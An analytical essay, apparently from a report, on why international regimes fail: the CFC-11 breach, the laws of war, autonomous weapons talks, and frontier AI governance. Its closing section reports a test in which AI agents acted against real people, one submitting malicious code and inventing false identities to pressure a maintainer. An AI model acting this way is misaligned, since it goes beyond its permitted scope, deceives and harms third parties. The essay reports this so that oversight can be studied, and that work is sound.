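The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010 for uses that release them into the air, and countries had reported making almost no CFC-11 since 2006. Manufacturers had used it mainly in insulating foam, which leaks the gas for decades. Scientists therefore expected emissions to continue but shrink as the gas in old foam ran out.

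In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that emissions of the gas had grown. CFC-11 survives in the air for roughly 57 years on average, so if all emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by about 1.7 per cent a year. A slower fall means that CFC-11 is still being emitted. The concentration fell by about 0.85 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4 per cent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, the researchers estimated that emissions had risen after 2012 by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter.

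Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have explained some of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline, and more detailed simulations suggested that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the estimate. But circulation did not explain all of the slowdown. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown by 50 per cent, which the simulations reproduced only when emissions rose. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

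To find the source, researchers turned to monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where polluted air sometimes arrives from China. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined the stations' measurements with models that use weather data to trace plumes to their origin. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, some of the researchers estimated that emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 were around 7,000 tonnes a year above the earlier level, roughly half of the global increase, and came mostly from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces.

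The plumes could not show which industry was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 21 Chinese factories, and 18 admitted using CFC-11 even though they knew it was illegal, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Zakázaná látka CFC-11 rozpouštěla ozonovou vrstvu*. Company representatives told investigators that everyone in the business did it. Chinese officials at first told the other parties that inspectors had found only small amounts, far less than the atmospheric data implied. Arrests, seizures and the demolition of production equipment followed.

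*Factsheet for two papers* (2021), by NOAA, the American agency that first noticed the problem, gives later estimates of emissions in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

In 2019 the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell faster than in any year since measurements began in the late 1970s. The crackdown probably explains much of the drop, but production in eastern China seems to have started falling during 2017–2018, possibly before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Unreported production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foams and other products, which will keep releasing it slowly after the factories have closed.

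### Why outside scientists found the breach

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report how much of each chemical their countries produce, import and export. A government may not know about a factory, or may know and choose not to report it. Each party must keep its national production within the limit, so China was apparently in breach whether or not its officials knew about the production. But the committee that reviews compliance works largely from reported figures, and China's were zero, so it had no reason to act. Self-reporting works better when a state isn't hiding anything. For example, Norway's own figures showed that it had missed its nitrogen oxide target under the Gothenburg Protocol.

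The scientists had some ties to the treaty system. The 1985 ozone convention had called for cooperation on monitoring and research, and the protocol has its own scientific panel, so NOAA credits the treaty's structures with detecting the problem. But the two networks that supplied the global data were research projects. No rule required anyone to look for hidden production, and nobody had the right to place an instrument downwind of a suspect region. The researchers could locate the Chinese emissions because South Korea and Japan happened to have suitable stations nearby. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall in emissions by 2019, with a wide margin of error. Nobody has identified where the rest occurred, because large areas have no such stations.

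In their first response, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* of 2018, the parties thanked the scientists, commissioned reports and asked members to disclose possible deviations, but named no country. A year later, in the Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any party that discovered it had exceeded its CFC-11 limit to explain the circumstances without undue delay. They also encouraged governments to consider banning the use of controlled chemicals as well as their production, and asked experts to identify gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

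Filling those gaps has been slow. In 2024 the parties set aside $400,000 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/1* to evaluate possible monitoring sites, and stressed consulting a country before taking exploratory measurements there. In November 2025 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* added $100,000 to continue the evaluation with the "voluntary participation" of the countries concerned. A year later, campaigners at the parties' meeting in Kigali were still asking for better coverage, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. Any country can still decline to host a station, just as it can decline to join the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

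The protocol does have penalties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring trade with North Korea in HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced many CFCs. They did not suspend China's rights, which looks defensible on the fifth question, since China was already closing the plants and a threat to its much larger trade might have made officials less willing to admit what they found.

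### The lawful leak

The protocol also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products, and this exemption may now matter more than the CFC-11 breach did. The drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of this material would escape and that its use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study published that April which found that feedstock use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

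One of the scientists who worked on CFC-11 told ČT24 that the illegal emissions might have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by up to several years if they had stayed high. The breach and the feedstock exemption could therefore do damage on a similar scale, but the illegal emissions fell within about two years of their discovery, while the feedstock emissions are lawful and would continue even if every country complied fully. The exemption may also make cheating easier, because CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, a common feedstock. The 2019 decision encouraged governments to stop anyone diverting feedstock to illegal production.

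The whaling judgment suggests one way to limit such an exemption without abolishing it, by asking whether the amount is reasonable for the stated purpose. For feedstock, that could mean comparing what a plant buys with what its products require. The biological weapons treaty has a similar clause for peaceful purposes, but the judges' method would be harder to use there. The court could compare Japan's sample sizes with its objectives because Japan had published both, whereas the Soviet Union had published nothing.

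### How far independent measurement can go

CFC-11 emissions are unusually easy to detect. The gas has no natural source, lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so a few remote stations can measure the total. Even so, researchers took more than five years to publish evidence that emissions had increased. Carbon dioxide emissions are far harder to monitor this way because forests and oceans absorb and release huge amounts of the gas.

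Good measurement may not settle a dispute even when the gas is suited to it. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is mostly a by-product of making a refrigerant, and the protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment requires countries to control it. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* says that global emissions are still well above what countries report. In 2024 the parties called for more monitoring and research into the sources, and in 2025 for more analysis. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the discrepancy was still on the agenda in November 2026. Atmospheric measurements show that the national reports add up to too little, but not which reports are wrong.

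Funding for the treaty is also shrinking. Rich countries finance a fund that helps developing countries replace the chemicals and run the licensing systems that catch illegal trade. The parties' technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Several donors thought this was too high because countries had not spent all of the previous round's money. The Kigali meeting agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

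China's government also had reasons to cooperate once the evidence was public. The producers were private firms breaking Chinese law, and the state lost little by closing them. Soviet officials, by contrast, had been protecting their own weapons programme.

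## Are the laws of war inadequate or disobeyed?

The Chinese government could close the CFC-11 plants because they belonged to private firms, but a government that wants to stop unlawful killing in war usually has to discipline its own army. International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs how armies and armed groups fight and how they treat prisoners, the wounded and civilians. It is separate from the ban on using force and binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined.

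With membership this wide, the first of the six questions seldom causes trouble. The dispute is over whether the rules forbid the killing, and what happens when they do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners and delivers aid in wars and promotes this body of law, has held since 2003 that the main problem is lack of respect for the law. Its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege (2024), writes in *Championing IHL compliance in contemporary armed conflict* that the ICRC has consistently named this as its most important challenge.

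### The ICRC's case

The ICRC repeated the claim in its 2024 Challenges Report, the latest in a series it presents to governments. More than 120 armed conflicts were under way, and the ICRC found deliberate violations "far too common". It also blamed carelessness, since targeting mistakes often killed large numbers of civilians. Its remedies would not change the text of the law. It said states should train and discipline their soldiers, prosecute war criminals and press their allies to comply.

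Some of the ICRC's evidence comes from its own staff, who see both violations and restraint, such as agreed medical evacuations. It also has research showing that fighters can change their behaviour under the existing rules. The ICRC's 2019 report *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* summarises a two-year study with academics of how restraint spreads among fighters. In the Philippine and Australian armies, soldiers with more training in the law adopted norms of restraint more fully. Training worked best when it was intensive and the instructor had credibility with the troops. Informal habits also mattered, and marching songs that glorified sexual violence could undo classroom training. Environmentalists influenced one armed group to change its practice of attacking oil pipelines.

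This is good evidence that obedience can improve without new rules, but it does not show how many civilians would still die if everyone obeyed, which is the question in the full-compliance check. The ICRC accepts that people would be killed even in a war whose parties respected the law well. No one seems to have estimated civilian deaths under full compliance for any recent war, and doing so would require knowing what commanders expected before each attack.

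The law professor Marco Sassòli, speaking on a panel described in ICRC's *Is the law of armed conflict in crisis*, said that journalists and campaigners understandably report only violations, so people think the law is broken more often than it is. Sassòli meant this as a defence of the law, but if armies obey it more than people think, more of the civilian deaths in war must be lawful than people think. On the same panel, Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the laws of war, attributed declining respect for the law to powerful states having largely stopped saying what they believed the law was. He said this left courts, scholars and campaigners to develop it, and that states are less likely to respect law that develops in ways they dislike.

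If the ICRC is right that the problem is disobedience, the later questions of the test help identify what kind. States that have joined the Geneva Conventions must search for people suspected of the gravest breaches, whatever their nationality, and bring them to justice. National courts therefore have the authority to respond, and not using it is an enforcement failure. Between states, the problem is that enforcement powers are largely missing. The ICRC and Switzerland led talks on improving compliance from 2011 to 2019, but five years later Droege still wrote that international law had no international enforcement mechanism.

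### The initiative begun in 2024

In September 2024, the ICRC and six states (Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa) launched a global initiative to renew political commitment to the laws of war. According to the ICRC's *Respect for IHL supports fundamental human rights in the most extreme circumstances*, the initiative "is not about developing new law" but about making existing law protect people in practice.

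Membership has grown quickly. The ICRC counted 89 additional states in September 2025. A year later, in a joint statement for the founders, Jordan's foreign minister, Ayman Safadi, gave a total of 118 and blamed much of the harm in current wars on deliberate disregard for the rules. According to Shorouk News' *وزير خارجية الأردن*, which reported the statement, 27 of the members were leading seven working groups to draft practical guidance. Sada El-Balad's *مؤتمر البحر الميت بالأردن يسلط الضوء على حماية المدنيين والعاملين* puts the total at 133 by early December 2026, although The National's *Jordan to host talks on upholding laws of war* (2026) gives 100. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined.

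The initiative has so far produced mostly documents. The ICRC consulted states twice in 2025 on protecting hospitals and civilian infrastructure and drew up preliminary recommendations. A conference at the Dead Sea on 7 December 2026 is due to produce a short political declaration. None of this gives violators more to lose, so the initiative relies on the managerial school's remedies of guidance and persuasion. These could help a careless or badly trained army but will probably do little to stop a government that has decided to bomb hospitals. The states whose current wars attract the most criticism are also largely outside the initiative.

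### What the rules permit

Critics of the ICRC's diagnosis argue that the rules themselves permit much of the killing. In 1994, the American scholars Chris Jochnick and Roger Normand argued in the Harvard International Law Journal that governments had deliberately written the laws of war to put military necessity first, so most of the violence they banned had little military use. They said that making other violence lawful also made it look legitimate and protected it from criticism. Their second article applied the argument to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led aircraft destroyed much of Iraq's electricity supply, cutting power to water and sewage plants.

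This argument depends mainly on two concepts. The first is the *military objective*, the only kind of object an army may attack. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank always qualifies. A school qualifies if soldiers are firing from it, and a power station may qualify if it supplies a military radar as well as a hospital.

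The second is *proportionality*. An army may attack a military objective knowing that civilians will die, unless it expects the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage to be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule compares the harm and the advantage that the commander expected from an attack, so a strike that kills more people than anyone could have foreseen may still be lawful. It does not compare the two sides' casualties, though people often use "proportionality" that way. The commander must also take all feasible precautions to reduce the harm, for example by choosing a smaller bomb.

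### One strike, two lawyers

Suppose an army wants to bomb a workshop, in a town, where its enemy repairs artillery. The workshop returns four guns a week to the front, and the bombing would close it for three weeks. It stands beside a block of flats. A night attack would kill about twenty residents, so the planners choose mid-morning, when most people are out, and expect to kill eight. The bomb will also break a water main, and doctors expect four more deaths from dirty water, which brings the expected civilian deaths to twelve.

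The army asks two lawyers, Hale and Orr, for advice. Both accept every figure. Hale approves the strike because an enemy offensive is likely within days and the strike would keep twelve guns out of it. Orr advises against it. The enemy could probably move the repairs elsewhere within a week, so Orr counts only the first four guns as a "concrete and direct" advantage, regards the other eight as speculation, and considers twelve deaths excessive for four guns.

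Even if Hale and Orr agreed on eight guns, they might still disagree, because the law doesn't set how many lives a gun is worth. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal similarly thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and harm to civilians.

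If the commander follows Hale's advice, the full-compliance check attributes all twelve deaths to the law under Hale's reading and to disobedience under Orr's. The critics can add that commanders judge attacks one at a time. A hundred strikes like this one would kill 1,200 civilians, and if each were lawful, the rule would set no limit on the total.

Defenders of the rule reply that a stricter one might protect fewer people. If the law forbade any attack that would kill a civilian, fighters would have good reason to operate beside flats, and armies would probably ignore the law. A fixed limit, such as one civilian per gun, might become a quota that commanders felt free to use up. Droege (2024), in *War and what we make of the law*, calls proportionality a balancing test, common in law, and says that it has saved many lives when armies applied it in good faith. The test assumes that all civilian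 lives carry equal weight, but commanders are tempted to give less weight to the enemy's civilians.

In an essay on whether the rules are inadequate or unenforced, Droege rejects the view that the law is unfit for its purpose, but accepts that some of the attacks people describe as "awful but lawful" may have been lawful. The critics and the ICRC are closer than they first appear, and disagree mainly over whether such attacks result from a fault in the law or from its misuse by governments that treat the legal limit as a standard of good conduct.

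### Violations presented as lawful

The ICRC describes a category between open violations and lawful killing, in which an army does something unlawful and defends it with a permissive interpretation of the rules. The 2024 Challenges Report calls this a "more corrosive tendency" than disobedience or carelessness. Most of its examples concern exceptions. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, as can a civilian while taking a direct part in the fighting. Some states apply these exceptions so readily that little remains of the rule. They also count military advantage generously while leaving long-term effects out of the harm, or treat feasible precautions as a matter of policy rather than law. Droege adds that some claim an entire category of civilian infrastructure as a military objective because it may offer an advantage, which the ICRC considers incompatible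 with the law.

This category falls under the second question of the six-question test, whether the rule forbade the conduct. The answer depends on whose reading of the rule is right. Variations on the workshop strike show the differences.

| The workshop strike | Did the rule forbid it? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The commander follows Hale's advice | Unsettled | Legal failure if Hale is right, disobedience if Orr is |
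| The army's lawyer won't count deaths from dirty water | Yes, on the ICRC's reading | Disobedience, unless the narrower reading becomes law |
| The commander knows the workshop is empty but says otherwise | Yes, on any reading | Disobedience with a false excuse |

Hale made a judgement within the rule, whereas the army's lawyer in the second row changed what the rule measures and would reach the same permissive answer in every later case. The ICRC therefore worries more about such interpretations than about individual mistakes. An excuse normally confirms the rule, but a wider exception can become law if enough states accept it.

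Outsiders also find it hard to expose a permissive interpretation. They can photograph the ruined flats, but the records of what the commander knew and how the lawyer counted are in the army's own files. The answer to the third question, about detection, therefore tends to be "no" even when the attack happened in public. The International Criminal Court's statute makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the harm was "clearly excessive", so a commander whose case reaches the court can have broken the rule without committing the crime.

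Clarifying the text, as advised earlier for ambiguous rules, is risky here because some of the states with the most influence over a new text prefer the permissive readings. The ICRC instead asks governments to interpret the rules in good faith and publishes its own interpretations, which are influential but not legally binding.

### Where the ICRC wants new rules

The ICRC takes a different position on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Their sensors look for a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that such weapons need not use AI. Mines fit the definition, as do automatic guns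 that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Armies have mostly used the more sophisticated systems against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, while a person watches and can intervene.

Existing law restricts autonomous weapons. An army may not use a weapon that it cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. If a drone will circle over an empty desert for six hours and attack any truck of a certain shape, the commander may be able to make that judgement. Beside a town, the judgement is harder because the same truck might carry shells at noon and flour at two.

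ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the law "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes an ICRC lawyer, Georgia Haines, who doubts that machines can read signs of injury or surrender as a human would. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants new rules to limit the types of target and how long, how widely and in what situations armies could use them.

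These proposals can be reconciled with the ICRC's general claim that the rules are adequate but armies disobey them, because the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. A ban would replace a difficult judgement about each launch with a simple prohibition on a type of weapon, much like the equipment rule for tankers that Mitchell studied. The ICRC's precedents are the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before the lasers were widely used, and the ban on anti-personnel mines, which followed weaker restrictions.

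The comparison with tankers is limited because an inspector could see whether a ship had the equipment, whereas a drone with a human operator may look the same as one without. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack. Unless states also agree on how to verify human involvement, a ban could have the same defect as the Tarrow treaty.

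The United States, Russia and Israel say that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) declared that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and "does not need to be modernized". Russia's solution is to implement the existing rules fully. The ICRC's diagnosis of the laws of war is nearly the same, but Russia uses it to argue against the ICRC's proposal.

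A Bulgarian article based on Newsweek's reporting, *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, quotes a paper that the United States submitted before the November 2026 talks. The United States argued that non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and update, and avoid creating a separate legal regime for states that ratify a treaty. It also denied that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and said that autonomy, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians. That is plausible for some weapons, since a more accurate missile may need a smaller warhead. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. Neither side has a controlled comparison, and a weapon's precision does not limit how many targets an army attacks with it.

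### The talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members whose protocols restrict particular arms. In 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft as a basis for negotiation. The draft would ban weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it has provisions on human control and realistic testing. It would not ban weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed a clause limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026)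 objected in January that the prohibitions in an earlier draft largely repeated existing law. Under the full-compliance check, a treaty that only repeats existing law prevents no additional harm unless it makes the old rules clearer or easier to enforce.

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, one of nine states that abstained, says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe.

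The weapons convention works by consensus, so 163 votes had little effect when its members met in Geneva from 16 November. The United States had proposed working on non-binding guidelines for five years. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reports that the chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while Britain, Germany and France wanted to leave its legal status open. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had sought a compromise.

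The members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disagreements had also kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the rules they already had.

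WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* observes that consensus favours the lowest common denominator. Supporters of a stricter treaty could instead leave the forum, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. The United States did not join that treaty, though it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could be much stricter, but it would probably not bind the countries most advanced in developing them. Supporters therefore have to choose between a text that permits too much, which makes "no" the likely answer to the second question, and a treaty that the main states have not joined, which makes "no" the likely answer to the first.

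### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

Some lawyers also see a *responsibility gap*. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly attacks a bus full of civilians, neither the commander who launched it nor the programmer intended the attack. The weapon itself can't stand trial, so there may be nobody to convict for the deaths.

Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that this debate has neglected the state. Individual and state responsibility operate side by side, so a state may owe reparation even when no person is guilty of a crime. The state must also offer guarantees against repetition, which for a faulty weapon could mean withdrawing or redesigning it. A breach does not generally require intent and the army is part of the state, so state responsibility looks easy to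 establish in the bus case.

State responsibility also requires a breach. The rules on attacks depend on what the commander could reasonably expect. If the weapon had passed every test and nobody could have foreseen the error, the attack may have been a lawful mistake, and the state would owe nothing under these rules. Boutin's argument is more useful at an earlier stage, when states develop or buy military AI. It holds that states have duties at that stage and are responsible if they fail to ensure that the systems comply with their international obligations. Under this approach, which Boutin calls "compliance by design", the question is whether the state tested the weapon near buses before sending it to a town.

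This also helps with systems that only recommend targets to a human. Boutin describes *automation bias*, the tendency of operators to follow a system's recommendation when they cannot properly evaluate it. An officer who approves each strike in a few seconds meets a formal requirement of human control but exercises little control. The state chose the system, the training and the time allowed, so it is fairer to look for fault in those choices than in the officer.

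State responsibility may close much of the gap at the second question but leaves the later ones open. The victims' government would need the test records, which the other army holds, and a court whose jurisdiction both states accept. Parts of the Geneva draft could help by requiring autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, which might leave a record of why a weapon fired.

### Whom each diagnosis suits

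People who explain why the laws of war fail usually have a stake in the answer. The ICRC is the law's best-known guardian and depends on governments and armed groups for access to prisons and war zones. By saying that the rules are sound but too often ignored, it protects the law from renegotiation at a bad time, and it can do so without naming a violator. Governments can also easily endorse this view, because each can assume that others are breaking the rules. The National quoted a Western diplomat who expected the Dead Sea conference to avoid mentioning specific violations, especially by major powers.

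Arguing that the law itself is inadequate can also be useful. Critics who say that the law permits the killing do not have to prove what any commander knew, but an army accused of a crime can use the same argument to claim that it obeyed the rules. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons need to show that existing law is insufficient, while states developing these weapons have an interest in defending it as complete.

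An interested party can still be right, so a better test is whether it supports the remedy its diagnosis implies. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient should want courts and inspectors to apply it. The United States has instead imposed sweeping sanctions on the International Criminal Court, as WGCU notes. Its objection to UN work on military AI also goes beyond whether the law is adequate, since it said in its 2025 *Explanation of vote* that it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI". Russia told the UN in 2024 that the answer was full implementation of existing law, but it has not joined the initiative set up to promote that.

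## Which failures occur under the rules that govern frontier AI now?

Governments accept that the laws of war cover AI weapons but disagree about whether those laws are enough. Outside war, it is harder to find an international rule written for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. International law puts hardly any direct duties on companies, so the rules that bind them are national or European, and much of the remaining governance consists of voluntary commitments.

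### What binds whom

General international law binds every state, whatever technology it uses. The Just Security article *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains how it applies to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting on their own. Under the principle of non-intervention, a state may not use an agent to interfere coercively in another state's affairs, for example by disrupting an election. Human rights treaties require states to protect rights such as privacy from harm by agents. States arguably also have a duty of *due diligence*, which requires them to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not harm other countries. The classic source for this duty is the Corfu Channel case, about the mines in Albanian waters.

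These rules have no provisions specific to models. A government that let a company train a dangerous model without safeguards might breach its duty of due diligence, but no international court seems to have decided what reasonable care requires for AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the only binding treaty on AI in general. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, only the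 EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it by September. Until the treaty enters into force, signatories need only avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

Ratification would not close every gap. The convention excludes national defence and lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments can apply its principles to companies directly or deal with companies in some other way. Its conference of the parties would interpret the text and monitor progress, but it would not be a court or impose sanctions.

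The EU's AI Act binds companies directly. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for regulators, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will help the Commission assess risks.

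| Source of rules | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 | Who can respond to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| General international law | States | In force, but vague about AI | Injured states, the Security Council, courts with consent |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU | Not in force by September | A conference of the parties, once it exists |
| EU AI Act | Companies that place models on the EU market | In force; enforceable since August | The Commission |
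| Voluntary commitments | Nobody, legally | Signed by some companies and governments | Critics, customers and other signatories |

A company that breaches the AI Act violates EU law rather than international law. The six questions still apply, but the enforcer is a regulator with jurisdiction over the company, more like a mine inspectorate than the Security Council. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so it is too early to say whether it will use them.

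The countries that host most frontier AI developers rely on their own law. According to Lawfare, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, then lifted the restrictions weeks later. No international body could have ordered a response this strong, and it depended on one government's view of its own security.

### Promises that are not law

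At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Each company sets its own limits. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing where appropriate and shared alerts about serious incidents.

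A company that ignores such a promise may deserve criticism, but it violates no international obligation, so the answer to the first of the six questions is "no".

Promises can still matter, as the Helsinki Accords did for Soviet dissidents. A binding law can also give a voluntary text legal consequences, as the EU's AI Act does for the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but a signatory can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties. A company that signs and then ignores the code loses that defence and may be in breach of the Act.

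### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

National rules might fill the gaps in international law. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, read the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and territories and the EU. They chose places that host no frontier developer and so must govern models built elsewhere, which excludes the United States and China. They recorded each provision separately and noted where they had searched for a rule and found none.

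The sample contains 127 prohibitions that concern general-purpose AI. Ninety forbid a use, such as making sexual images of children, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Most address manipulation, children's safety, surveillance and similar harms, for which the countries already had criminal or online safety laws. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. More of them deal with loss of control, meaning systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, but nearly three-quarters of those that address the gravest risks are in instruments from the United Arab Emirates. No prohibition in the sample states a level of capability at which it takes effect.

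Building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help is already illegal in many countries under ordinary criminal law. Schwab and colleagues left out such general laws, which do not deal with AI, as well as national security rules. But hardly anyone has forbidden companies to build or release a model that could give such help. A regulator can test a model for this capability before release, whereas a ban on misuse can be enforced only after someone misuses the model.

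Detection is weak even where a prohibition exists. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent include no means of detecting a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated company to monitor itself or do not specify who should monitor. Only about eight specify an outside monitor. Among the 39 absolute bans, which look strongest as written, 27 include no means of detection.

The sample includes nine public bodies dedicated to regulating AI. Five of them, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes for AI safety or security, have no enforcement powers. Governments set them up to study models and gave them no power to order changes, so this is a case of missing enforcement powers, or of no binding duty at all, rather than a failure by the institutes to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, of which only six are in binding law. The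 EU's AI Office is the only evaluation body in the sample that can act on what it finds.

The count of five out of nine also understates the strength of oversight. Of the 144 bodies the researchers identified, 48 per cent have enforcement powers, often because they already regulated banks, broadcasters or personal data. A bank is unlikely to ignore guidance from the supervisor that licenses it. An expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". But these older powers mostly apply to businesses that use a model, and outside the EU and South Korea almost no binding duty applies to the company that built it. Even if every company obeyed every rule in the sample, the most severe risks would remain largely unregulated, so the main failure is legal.

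### A test that reached real people

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to find protected information in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

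Across ten runs, AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm.

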